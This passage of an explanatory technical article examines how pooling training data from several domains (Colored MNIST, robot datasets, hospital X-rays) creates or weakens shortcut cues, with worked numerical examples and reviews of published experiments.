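| First average gradient on the core feature's weight | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Background's weight after training | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Core feature's weight after training | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Accuracy in the new domain | 5% | 75% | 75% |

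In case 1, the background agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled pictures, and the core feature agrees in 75%. Because the two features are wrong independently of each other, the loss is lowest when each weight equals the logarithm of the odds that its feature is right. These weights are ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the background and ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10 for the core feature. Because the background's weight is larger, the model always predicts the label the background indicates, even when the core feature disagrees. The core feature affects only the model's confidence, which is about 94% when the two agree and 65% when they don't. In the new domain, the model is therefore right 5% of the time, while the core feature alone would be right 75% of the time.

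On the pooled data, following the background is right 85% of the time and following the shape only 75%, so a correctly working optimiser gives the background more weight. The shape is the core feature, and its weight of 1.10 is exactly what it would be if the pictures had no backgrounds. The model has therefore learned the core feature in full, which rules out gradient starvation.

In case 2, the background is slightly misleading in B, but its average gradient is still negative and it ends up with a weight of 0.73. The core feature now determines every answer, but the background still affects the model's confidence, which is 86% when the two features agree and 59% when they don't.

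The outcome changes when the background agrees with the label in 55% of B's pictures. Above that, its pooled agreement exceeds the core feature's 75%. The background can therefore determine every answer even when it is only slightly better than chance in B, because it is so reliable in A.

Averaging removes the cue completely only in case 3, where its correlations in the two domains cancel. They cancel only if the domains have equal weight. Suppose A supplied four times as many pictures as B and training averaged over all of them. The background would agree with the label in 77% of the pooled pictures and get a weight of ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21, more than the core feature's. The model would follow the background even though the background disagrees with the label in 95% of B's pictures.

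*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) works through nearly the same example with squared error as the loss. The core feature again agreed with the label 75% of the time, and the cue, a colour, agreed 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other. The pooled model's answers always matched the colour, so in a domain where the colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model was wrong 90% of the time. Its loss there was 0.985, almost double the 0.5 of a model that always outputs zero. In a second example, the core feature agreed 90% of the time and the colour agreed 80% and 75% of the time in the two domains. The model's answers then always matched the core feature, as in case 2, but the colour still raised its loss in the reversed domain from 0.18 to 0.28.

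Neural networks behave similarly on Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made by colouring handwritten digits red or green. The networks must tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, an average of 85%, as in case 1.

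When Pezeshki and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the pooled data and tested it on images where the colour matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored 23.7%. With the digits removed and only the colour left, it scored 9.4%, about what a pure colour rule would get. It scored higher with the digits present, so it had learned something about their shapes. It also scored 91.1% on the training images, more than any rule based only on the colour and the digit's class could achieve, so it must have memorised some individual images.

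### Zero on average, but not in each domain

Gradient descent stops changing a weight when its average gradient reaches zero, even if the gradient in each domain is not zero. When training ends in case 1, the gradient on the background's weight is −0.085 in A and +0.085 in B. Training on A alone would raise the weight to ln 19 = 2.94, and training on B alone would lower it to 1.10. The pooled value of 1.73 lies between them. In case 3, the average gradient on the background's weight is zero from the start, but the separate gradients are still −0.34 and +0.34 after the core feature's weight has reached 1.10.

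The core feature's best weight, however, is 1.10 in A, in B and in the pool. Comparing the domains would therefore distinguish the core feature from the background in this example, which the average gradient alone cannot do.

The order in which training uses the data can also matter. Xu, Gu and Fang proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (2024) for matrix sensing, the problem of estimating an unknown table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. In their version, the table is the sum of a core part, which is the same in every domain, and a cue, which varies. Training on batches pooled across domains recovers the core part plus the average of the cue. If each step uses data from only one domain and the steps are large, training recovers the core part and almost none of the cue.

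Early in training, each step multiplies the model's reliance on the cue by a factor that depends on the domain. Suppose the factor is 1.9 in one domain and 0.3 in another. A step on the averaged gradient multiplies reliance by the mean of the two, 1.1, so reliance grows by 10% per step. Alternating between the domains multiplies it by 1.9 × 0.3 = 0.57 every two steps, so it shrinks.

The proof requires the cue to vary so much between domains, relative to its average, that its direction reverses in some of them. It therefore would not cover a situation like case 1, where the background favours the right label in both domains. The model in the proof is also much simpler than an image classifier.

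### Averaging as a logical OR

Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging gradients to a logical OR, because a weight change that lowers the loss in domain A *or* domain B will usually remain in the average. A rule that holds in every domain should lower the loss in A *and* B.

They illustrate this with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one, red arrows mark the best moves, and in the other, someone has written in the solutions by hand. A reader could solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and copying the notes, without learning any chess, but this would not work in a third book that had neither. A reader could learn chess from either book, but could learn to follow the arrows only from the first.

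The model with two weights shows how little averaging does to prevent this. Suppose the pictures from B have no background, so that b = 0 and B's gradient on the background's weight is always zero. The first average gradient is −0.225, half its value with A alone, so the model learns the cue more slowly. But nothing in B pushes the weight back down, so training still takes it to 2.94, the same value as with A alone.

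When each of d domains has its own cue, the average gradient on each cue starts at 1/d of its value in that cue's domain. The gradient on the core feature does not shrink, because every domain contributes to it. Adding domains therefore makes the model more likely to learn the core feature before training ends.

Parascandolo and colleagues see two further obstacles to learning the core rule. First, training stops once the loss is low enough, so a network that gets there using cues doesn't go on to learn the rule. Second, the gradient for each example is calculated separately, and every pattern in a single example seems relevant. What the network learns then depends on how training combines these gradients.

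A geometric mean would act more like a logical AND. If the cue's gradient has size 0.45 in one domain and 0 in the other, the ordinary average is 0.225 but the geometric mean is 0. The core feature's gradient has size 0.25 in both domains, so both means are 0.25. The AND-mask is based on this idea and updates a weight only if the domains' gradients sufficiently agree in sign.

Averaging gradients is only loosely like a logical OR. Gradients of −0.45 and +0.45 average to zero even though both domains contain a signal, so averaging is closer to a weighted vote. OR describes averaging well when each domain's cue is absent from the others, as in the chess books.

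### Spirals, blobs and patchwork solutions

Parascandolo and colleagues call a solution "patchwork" if the network combines different tricks for different domains, and they built a synthetic dataset to study such solutions. Each example is a list of numbers. Two of the numbers are the core feature, and they place the example on one of two interlocking spirals, one for each class. The boundary between the spirals is hard for a network to learn. The remaining numbers are the cue, and they place the example in one of two blobs, also one for each class. The blobs are easy to separate, but their positions differ between domains.

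In their illustration with two domains, a vertical line separates the blobs in A and a horizontal line separates them in B. When the domains are combined, the natural boundary is a diagonal, which classifies every example in both correctly. Suppose A's blobs are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and B's are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), with the first of each pair in class +1. For a linear model that starts at zero, the first gradient is (−0.5, 0) in A and (0, −0.5) in B, so the average is (−0.25, −0.25). Both weights grow equally, and the model learns to classify by the sign of the sum of the two coordinates. Training on either domain alone would change only one weight, so the model would not learn the diagonal.

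The main experiments used 32 domains and 32 cue coordinates, with the blobs placed at random. Because 32 random directions in 32 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, a single linear rule can classify all the blobs correctly. It's a good rule by most ordinary standards. Parascandolo and colleagues note that it has a large margin and small weights, is quick to learn, tolerates noise, and works perfectly on new data from the same domains.

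Each test example had its own random cue values, so a network that used only the blobs could do no better than guess. Ordinary training did not do significantly better than guessing, even with common remedies for overfitting such as dropout and penalties on large weights. The test is deliberately hard, since the cue perfectly predicts the label in every training domain and the core feature is much harder to learn.

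Ordinary training did learn the spirals, but only with 1,024 domains. Part of the reason may be that no simple rule classifies blobs in so many random places. With 32 coordinates, the chance that one linear rule through the origin classifies all the blobs correctly is about one half with 64 domains and practically zero with several hundred. A nonlinear network can still memorise the blobs' positions, which may be why a few hundred domains were not enough.

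Parascandolo and colleagues also measured how much of the core signal remained in the average gradient. They computed an untrained network's gradient on data from 16 domains, then computed it again after shuffling the cue values among the examples, so that only the spirals still predicted the label. Across the network's weights, the two gradients had a correlation of about 0.4. The average gradient therefore contains the core signal, but this signal accounts for only about 16% (0.4²) of the gradient's variation across weights. They describe it as "drowned" by the signal from the blobs. The balance could be different later in training, since they took these measurements before training began.

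They also propose a score for how much a solution depends on pooling. Start from the trained weights w* and choose a domain e. Consider every set of weights w that a continuous path from w* can reach while keeping the loss in e within a small amount ε of its value at w*. For domain e, all these weights are about equally good. The inconsistency of w* is the largest difference between the loss in e and the loss in another domain e′ over these weights and all pairs of domains:

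I(w*) = max |Lₑ′(w) − Lₑ(w)|

The *consistency* of a training method is minus the average inconsistency of the solutions it reaches from random starting weights.

The diagonal rule has high inconsistency. The second coordinate is always zero in A, so reversing the sign of its weight does not change A's loss but makes every answer in B wrong.

Taken literally, however, the score can also penalise the core rule if a domain has a perfect cue of its own. Starting from a network that uses only the spirals, one could gradually add a rule for A's blobs and then remove the rule for the spirals. The loss in A would stay low throughout, but the final network would fail in B. Parascandolo and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical analysis by considering only small changes to the trained weights, near which they approximate each domain's loss by a quadratic bowl. If the bowls' axes line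 up and both bowls have their minimum of zero at the same point, the inconsistency is ε times the largest ratio between the domains' curvatures in any direction. For example, it is 20ε if the loss in one domain curves 20 times as sharply as in the other.

### What the argument assumes

Case 1 violates the argument's assumption that cues conflict or disappear from one domain to the next. The background's first gradient is negative in both domains, so a rule that accepts only changes whose gradients have the same sign in every domain would also accept the background. The same is true if grass is behind 80% of the cows in one domain and 90% in the other.

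Parascandolo and colleagues respond that each picture could count as its own domain. Some cow pictures have no grass, but all of them should show a cow, so only the cow passes the test. As they acknowledge, this test might also reject the cow if some pictures labeled "cow" do not show one. The core feature in the two-weight example would have the same problem, because it is wrong in a quarter of the pictures.

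Their argument also assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the core feature. If the core feature is easier, the network may reach a low loss before it learns the cue. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can help in this case by keeping the network from learning weaker features that would lead to overfitting.

Comparing gradients weight by weight works best when core features and cues depend on different weights. They do in the two-weight model, but in a deep network both can depend on the same weight. Gradients from different domains might then have the same sign for different reasons, or opposite signs on a weight that the core feature depends on. The mathematical analysis largely avoids this problem by assuming that the curvature of the loss is independent along each weight.

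Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much of the problem averaging causes. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that even one of the chess books contains everything needed to learn chess. They think learning the arrows is harmless if the network also learns chess, but that gradient starvation prevents it from doing so. In support, they report a Colored MNIST experiment in which they replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. The resulting network scored 68.4% where the colours were reversed, compared with 23.7% for ordinary training on the same pooled data. It still used colour, but shape usually decided its answer. Pooled training can therefore produce a network that relies mainly on the core feature. However, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for this experiment with access to the test domain, which someone facing a new domain would not have.

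## How combining domains strengthens or weakens a cue

In the two-weight example, the background already predicted the label in domain A, and averaging did not remove that link. A between-domain cue, such as a scanner's texture, becomes linked to the label only when the domains are pooled. Suppose that 30% of the patients at hospital A have a disease, against 5% at hospital B. The odds of disease are then 0.43 (30 to 70) at A and 0.053 (5 to 95) at B, so in the pooled data, knowing that a scan came from A rather than B multiplies the odds by about 8, although the cue doesn't help predict disease within either hospital. For the two hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied, the factor is about 43.

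A model that recognises the scanner will use that cue even if it also reads the lungs well. Suppose a shadow is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. At hospital A, the shadow raises the odds of disease from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of 63%. At hospital B, it raises them from 0.053 to 0.21, or 17%. The model therefore classifies a patient with the shadow as sick at A and healthy at B. These predictions are good as long as each hospital's disease rate stays the same. But at a third hospital with A's scanner and B's disease rate, the model would predict 63% instead of the correct 17%.

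*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) traces links between domain and label to a hidden cause that influences both. The domain also shapes some features of the input, so those features predict the label in the pooled data, although they neither cause it nor result from it. In the paper's example with cows and camels, the hidden cause could be the country where someone took the picture. With hospitals, it could be how serious a patient's condition is, if serious cases tend to go to one hospital.

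The size of the link has a simple formula when there are two equally large domains and the two properties are independent within each. Let u be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let v be 1 for a scan with A's texture and 0 otherwise. Their covariance (the average of uv minus the product of the two averages, which is zero for unrelated properties) is

cov(u, v) = ¼ × (difference in the average of u) × (difference in the average of v)

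For the two hospitals, this gives ¼ × 0.25 × 1 = 0.0625. Pooling creates a link only when the domains differ in the frequency of both the disease and the texture. Otherwise, at least one of the differences is zero, and so is the covariance.

### Two datasets with nothing in common

Robot training data is likely to have this problem because laboratories usually record their own tasks in their own rooms with their own cameras. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the strength of the link between task and viewpoint when two equally large sub-datasets share neither. Let u now be the task and v the viewpoint, and assume as before that they are independent within each sub-dataset.

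The result uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A value that never changes has an entropy of 0, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing v reduces the uncertainty about u. Xing and colleagues measure the link by the normalised mutual information, which compares this number with the total uncertainty:

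normalised mutual information = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

It is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

To identify a task in the pooled data, one needs 1 bit to say which sub-dataset it belongs to, plus the average uncertainty that remains inside the sub-datasets. Writing u₁ and u₂ for the task in each sub-dataset,

H(u) = 1 + ½ [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]

and the same holds for the viewpoint:

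H(v) = 1 + ½ [H(v₁) + H(v₂)]

The mutual information is exactly 1 bit. Since the sub-datasets share no viewpoints, any viewpoint reveals which of them a demonstration came from. That settles 1 bit of the uncertainty about the task, and independence within each sub-dataset means that the viewpoint reveals nothing further. With C for the sum of the four entropies inside the sub-datasets, H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, so

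normalised mutual information = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, then C = 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, all four entropies are 2 bits, so C = 8 and the result is 1/3.

The shared information is still 1 bit in the more varied data, but it is a smaller fraction of the total. The viewpoint still reveals the sub-dataset with certainty, but a robot that relies on viewpoint alone now picks the right task only one time in four, so it must also use the instruction to do well in training. It could still use the viewpoint to rule out half the tasks and the instruction to choose among the rest. This robot would fail if asked to do a task from one sub-dataset while seeing the viewpoint of the other.

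The measure also treats the two factors symmetrically, so it can understate a perfect cue. Suppose each sub-dataset has a single task but 16 equally common viewpoints. C is again 8 bits and the normalised mutual information is again 1/3, yet each of the 32 viewpoints completely determines the task. Having more viewpoints may make the shortcut harder to learn, but that depends on the learner, which the formula does not take into account.

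### When the datasets overlap

Xing and colleagues' second proposition concerns sub-datasets that share some values. For each factor, they take the values that occur in both sub-datasets and add up how often those values occur in each. Summing over both factors gives a measure of overlap, K, which runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared). The proposition is that

normalised mutual information ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

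The right-hand side equals the earlier result when K = 0. When K = 4, it is zero for any positive C, so complete overlap should remove the link.

A small example contradicts this. Let u and v each be 0 or 1. They are independent within each sub-dataset, and each equals 1 with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Both values occur in both sub-datasets, so K = 4 and the bound is zero. But the covariance formula gives ¼ × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the pooled data, u and v agree 82% of the time, and their normalised mutual information is about 0.32. If the probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001 instead, the bound would still be zero, but u and v would agree 99.8% of the time.

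The error is in the proof, which Xing and colleagues give in an appendix. Mutual information depends on the ratio of how often two values occur together to how often they would if they were independent. For shared values, the proof replaces this ratio in the pooled data with the ratio inside one sub-dataset, which is 1 by assumption. In the example, both factors have the value 1 in 41% of the pooled cases, while independence would give 25%, so the true ratio is 1.64. The replacement is valid if every shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues don't state this condition in the proposition or the proof.

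With the condition added, the bound holds and supports the sensible advice that sub-datasets should share tasks or viewpoints in similar proportions. It does not show that including every viewpoint in every sub-dataset is enough. If a laboratory recorded 999 demonstrations from its usual camera position and one from another laboratory's, the two laboratories' viewpoints would overlap, but the camera position would still be enough to identify the laboratory nearly every time.

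### Robots that follow the camera

Xing and colleagues ran experiments that do not depend on that proof. They studied *policies*, models that turn camera images, and usually a written instruction, into robot arm movements. Many policies learn from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined a widely used selection of 27 OXE sub-datasets. Each was far less varied than ordinary image datasets, and images from different sub-datasets formed separate clusters with little overlap. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

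In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task that occurs in one sub-dataset, Bridge. All three consistently went for a Coke can instead, a task found only in another sub-dataset, RT-1. Something in the scene probably resembled RT-1's recordings and outweighed the instruction, but Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which features the policies relied on.

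They therefore built a controlled version in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. In each of ten tasks, the arm had to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. The bowl's starting position varied between tasks, and the instruction varied to match. The tasks were split into two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles. In the test, the policy had to do tasks from one sub-dataset while seeing them from the other's angles. They measured the success rate, and people also watched each trial and scored it 1 if the robot clearly attempted the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it followed the instruction, even unsuccessfully. The *shortcut degree* is the average of these scores.

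This score separates two kinds of failure that a success rate counts together. For example, a robot may reach for the right bowl and drop it, or it may reach for where the bowl was in other recordings.

Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset reduced reliance on the shortcut, and so did moving the two ranges closer together. Adding more bowl positions, or intermingling the positions of the two sub-datasets, usually helped too. The exception was a policy that received no instructions, for which more bowl positions did not help. All three policies in the test went from complete reliance on the shortcut, with no successes, to at least some successes. One of them, π0 (pi-zero), had already been trained on large robot datasets, so earlier exposure to varied data did not prevent the problem. Reliance on the shortcut generally faded before the robot learned to complete the task.

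These tests show that variety and overlap can matter, but not how much they matter in typical data. Xing and colleagues searched for the range of angles where each policy's behaviour changed, and used different settings for different policies.

Extra variety also hurt performance in one test, where giving each task its own viewpoint raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but reduced the success rate of MiniVLA, a small policy that takes instructions, to zero. Mutual information explains this well. If five tasks share each of two viewpoints, the viewpoint provides 1 bit of the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten equally common tasks. If every task has its own viewpoint, the viewpoint provides all 3.3 bits, so viewpoint and task are no longer independent within each sub-dataset. Some real sub-datasets in OXE have the same flaw. In one, people moving about in the background happened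 to change the scene at about the same times as the task changed.

Xing and colleagues also suggest why policies tend to follow the image rather than the instruction. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first gradient on a factor is proportional to the distance between that factor's values in the two sub-datasets. OXE's sub-datasets differ more in their images than in the wording of their instructions, so the weights on visual factors would grow faster. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features that are easy to extract, but a linear model's first training step is weak evidence about a large policy after thousands of steps.

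### Data that connects two domains

In an experiment with a physical robot arm, Xing and colleagues further trained the π0 policy on two sets of 20 demonstrations. In one set, the arm put a tissue bag on a plate, always filmed by the left camera. In the other, it did the same with a snack bag, always filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction specified which one to pick up. With the cameras swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of the trials.

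They then tried two remedies. First, they used both cameras to film demonstrations with a third object. Second, without making new recordings, they used a model that generates images of a scene from new angles to produce right-camera versions of the left-camera pictures, and vice versa.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
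| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the original two still appeared from one camera each. If the third object made up half of each camera's demonstrations, the normalised mutual information between camera and object would fall from 1 to 0.4, so the link would weaken but not disappear. The camera alone would no longer determine the task, though, and the policy would have to use the instruction at least to recognise the third object. Apparently it then used the instruction for the other two as well. There were only about ten trials per condition, and the experiment did not control for the effect of having more demonstrations, but the rise from 20% to 75% is large.

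Xing and colleagues also tested a related technique, swapping the objects in existing images, in a harder version of the experiment where the camera, the tablecloth and the object all varied together. Pasting each object into the other's scenes reduced the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. They report no success rates for this test, so the robot may have reached for the right object without always completing the task.

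Collecting more of the same data should not make a cue less predictive. *PerturBot* (2026) makes this point about robot demonstrations in general. If the left camera still films only the tissue bag, the two are as perfectly associated in 2,000 demonstrations as in 20.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, later repeated the LIBERO test with another policy and found the same basic failure. The policy never succeeded with swapped viewpoints, and its shortcut degree was 0.73. When they trained the policy to predict features of the future scene that stay the same across viewpoints and backgrounds, its success rate rose to 58% and its shortcut degree fell to 0.05.

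Whether a policy learns a shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several policies on the same two LIBERO tasks with widely separated viewpoints. When the viewpoints were swapped, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials and MiniVLA in all of them. The smaller SmolVLA never did, but it was not robust either, completing the right task only 10% of the time. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with an earlier version raised the shortcut rate from 0% to 45%. The vision-language model with the highest average benchmark score produced a policy with a low success rate and a high shortcut rate, so a better general-purpose model did not necessarily make a more reliable policy.

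Gerigk and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a second cue that points the same way. On a physical robot, a purple cup always went to the left in training and a green cup to the right. With the colours swapped, the SmolVLA variant with the earlier vision-language model took the shortcut in 17.5% of trials. When a blue towel in the background also accompanied the purple cup during training, it took the shortcut in every trial, and its success rate fell from 57.5% to zero. They trained only one policy per condition, but the size of the change suggests that connecting two domains through one factor may not be enough if they still differ in others.

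### Adding a domain where the cue reverses

The robot experiments mostly changed how two domains overlapped. Colored MNIST allows a cleaner test of adding a whole domain, because the experimenter sets how often colour agrees with the label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) started with three domains in which colour agreed with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images. They then tested two versions of a fourth domain, one with 70% agreement, the same direction as in most of the data, and one with 20%, the reverse direction.

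They trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out. The first figure in each table cell is the share of training images whose colour agrees with the label, assuming equally large domains. The second is the accuracy on the left-out domain after ordinary training.

| Domain left out (how often colour agrees) | Original three domains | With the 70% domain added | With the 20% domain added |
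|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% → 61.9% | 53% → 72.8% | 37% → 58.4% |
| 80% | 50% → 66.3% | 57% → 74.7% | 40% → 67.0% |
| The added domain | – | 60% → 73.3% | 60% → 64.2% |
| 10% | 85% → 26.5% | 80% → 16.3% | 63% → 52.6% |

In the bottom row, colour in the test domain mostly points to the wrong label. Adding the 70% domain left accuracy very low, at 16.3%, while adding the 20% domain raised it to 52.6%. The gap between the best and worst domains was 58 points with the 70% domain and 14 points with the 20% domain.

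The two-weight model from the previous section predicts most of this pattern. It follows whichever feature is more reliable in the pooled data, and the digit's shape is right 75% of the time. Colour is right 85% of the time in the original training data and 80% after adding the 70% domain, so the model should follow colour in both cases. Adding the 20% domain instead lowers colour's accuracy to 63%, so the model should follow shape.

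In this model, an added domain can bring colour's pooled agreement below 75% without reversing the cue. If colour agrees in 90% and 80% of the images in two equally large domains, a third domain of the same size is enough when colour agrees there less than 55% of the time, which makes colour almost useless in that domain. A strongly reversed domain can be smaller. At 20% agreement, it would need to supply only a little over 15% of all the images.

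That is not enough to make real networks rely on shape alone. Following shape would give 75% on the reversed domain, but the trained network scored only 52.6%. The row for the added domain also suggests that colour kept some influence. In both versions, the training data came from the same three domains, with colour agreement of 90%, 80% and 10%, so a network that used only shape should score about the same on both tests. The trained network scored 73.3% where colour agreed 70% of the time and 64.2% where it agreed 20% of the time.

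The gap is also smaller partly because accuracy is lower elsewhere. Accuracy on the 90% domain was 58.4% when training included the 20% domain and 72.8% when it included the 70% domain. With the 90% domain left out, colour agrees with the label in only 37% of the remaining images, so a network may learn to use colour in reverse. A reversed domain helps when it offsets the existing correlation, but too much reversed data creates the opposite shortcut.

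The drop from 26.5% to 16.3% in the bottom row is only weak evidence that the 70% domain did harm. Salaudeen and Koyejo chose the training settings for these tests using data from the test domain, which can favour a network that has learned colour poorly. When they chose the settings without that data, ordinary training on the original three domains scored only 10.0%. It is safer to conclude that the 70% domain did not help.

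Averaging also failed to make full use of the 20% domain. On the same data, a method that puts extra weight on the training domain with the highest loss scored 71.4% on the reversed domain, close to the 75% maximum. When the 70% domain replaced the 20% domain, the method scored 36.4%, so it worked well only when the training data contained a domain that contradicted the cue.

### Designing data to break a cue

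Often no available domain reverses the cue. Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, tried to make up for this with artificial pictures. Their hardest training sets linked two properties perfectly. In one, Color-Fruit, each of five fruits came in a single colour, such as yellow for bananas, so nothing in the training set could show whether "banana" referred to the shape or to the yellow. The network had to name both the fruit and its colour, and the test included combinations it had never seen, such as a blue banana.

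The extra dataset, called the source domain, contained simple coloured silhouettes of objects that were not fruits. Shape, colour, lightness, texture and background varied independently, with every combination equally common. The dataset could therefore teach a network to distinguish shape from colour without any pictures of unusually coloured fruit, such as blue bananas.

Adding these pictures to an ordinary network's training data did not help. Its accuracy on unseen combinations was 1.5% without them and 1.1% with them, below the 4% expected from guessing. The method worked only with a network that kept a separate internal representation for each property. The researchers set it to use the shape representation for the fruit and the colour representation for its colour, and they prevented the fruit pictures from changing either representation. Accuracy on unseen combinations was then 40.7%,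 compared with 2.9% for the same type of network without the extra data. Accuracy on familiar combinations fell from 100% to 95.5%.

Whether the properties varied independently mattered more than the extra pictures. On animal silhouettes, Saranrittichai and colleagues compared the normal source domain, where shape and colour were independent, with one in which each shape always had the same colour. They scored both by the harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen combinations, which is low if either accuracy is low. The score was 33.5% for the normal domain and 2.5% for the linked one.

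The extra data also has to vary in the same properties as the real task. Including different backgrounds in the source domain raised the score on animals, which appeared on several backgrounds, from 31.5% to 41.3%. It made no real difference for the fruits, which all had the same plain background. The method also greatly reduced accuracy on familiar combinations when the task was far from the simple silhouettes. On photographs of clothes, that accuracy fell from 92.7% to 32.7%, while accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 1.8% to 17.0%.

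Editing existing pictures is another way to obtain the missing combinations. Moving a real cow to a desert is impractical, but we can randomly change the colours in a photograph. Ilse and colleagues describe this as simulating an intervention, meaning that the edited pictures resemble those we would get if we could set the cue independently of the label. This works if the edits change only features that the domain produces, not those tied to the label.

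Researchers tested ten image changes by training a classifier to recognise an image's domain after each one, and kept the changes that made this hardest. For Colored MNIST, they kept random shifts in hue and position. Accuracy on the domain with reversed colours rose from 17.1% to 74.1%, almost the maximum.

Using more augmentations did not necessarily improve accuracy. With all ten applied at once, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 65.4%. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, accuracy fell from 67.1% with no augmentations to 58.8% with all ten, while the selected augmentations gave 74.9%. Random rotation contributed to the drop, probably because animals and people are usually upright and the network had been using this. The selection method may miss such a problem because it measures how much information about the domain an augmentation removes,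 and the augmentation may also remove information about the label.

### Which new hospital would help?

The effect of a new domain depends on which combinations of cue and label it adds. Hospitals A and B from the earlier example have disease rates of 30% and 5%. The table shows how much A's scanner texture multiplies the odds of disease in the pooled data after adding a third hospital with as many patients as each of them.

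| Third hospital | Disease rate with A's texture | Disease rate without it | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 5% | 8.1 |
| A's scanner, 30% disease | 30% | 5% | 8.1 |
| A's scanner, 5% disease | 17.5% | 5% | 4.0 |
| B's scanner, 30% disease | 30% | 17.5% | 2.0 |
| Its own scanner, 60% disease | 30% | 32.5% | 0.9 |

Adding a third hospital with A's scanner and A's disease rate leaves the cue unchanged. Adding one with A's scanner and B's disease rate, or B's scanner and A's disease rate, weakens it. Adding both of these mixed hospitals would remove the cue, because the disease rate would be 17.5% with either texture.

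Adding the hospital in the last row almost removes the link between A's texture and the disease, but it makes the new hospital's own texture a cue. The odds of disease in images with that texture are about 7 times the odds in images from the other two hospitals together. If we checked only the original cue, this hospital would look like the best one to add.

The number of patients from the new hospital matters too. If the hospital with A's scanner and 5% disease prevalence contributed 100 patients instead of 1,000, A's texture would still multiply the odds by 7.3. A developer could give those patients more weight in training, but a network can easily memorise a few patients repeated many times.

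For a within-domain cue, such as grass behind cows, the new farm has to weaken the link between grass and cows; matching the label frequencies is not enough. In the two-weight model, grass no longer determines the answers once it is a less reliable cue than shape in the pooled pictures. The threshold is harder to predict for a real network because it also depends on how easily the network can learn each feature.

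## Pooled training in medicine, security and language agents

Zech and colleagues' 2018 pneumonia study was an early test of pooling medical images. On a test set drawn from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, their network scored higher after training on both hospitals than after training on only one. But ranking patients by hospital alone also scored well on such a test set, so a network could raise its score either by detecting pneumonia better or by recognising the scanner.

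Zech and colleagues drew subsamples in which the hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia was. When it was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on X-rays from a third.

### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues ran a much larger test on about 650,000 frontal chest X-rays from four public collections: MIMIC from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, the NIH's collection, and PadChest from Spain. They used nine labels, including pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), "any disease" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on that hospital's images plus those of a second, then tested both networks on patients from both hospitals. They made 108 comparisons, covering four starting hospitals, three possible additions to each, and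 nine labels.

This design favours pooling, because only the second network was trained on images from both test hospitals. Adding the second hospital still lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. Some of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images. When Compton and colleagues cut the pooled training set to the size of the single hospital's, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of the comparisons.

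Adding a hospital's data almost always helped with cardiomegaly but seldom with pneumonia, although both diseases are several times as common at some of the hospitals as at others. A large difference in disease rates therefore doesn't predict harm by itself. Compton and colleagues suggest that the network relies less on the hospital as a clue for cardiomegaly because cardiomegaly is easier to see. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia. They also mention other possible reasons, such as hospitals labelling the same disease differently.

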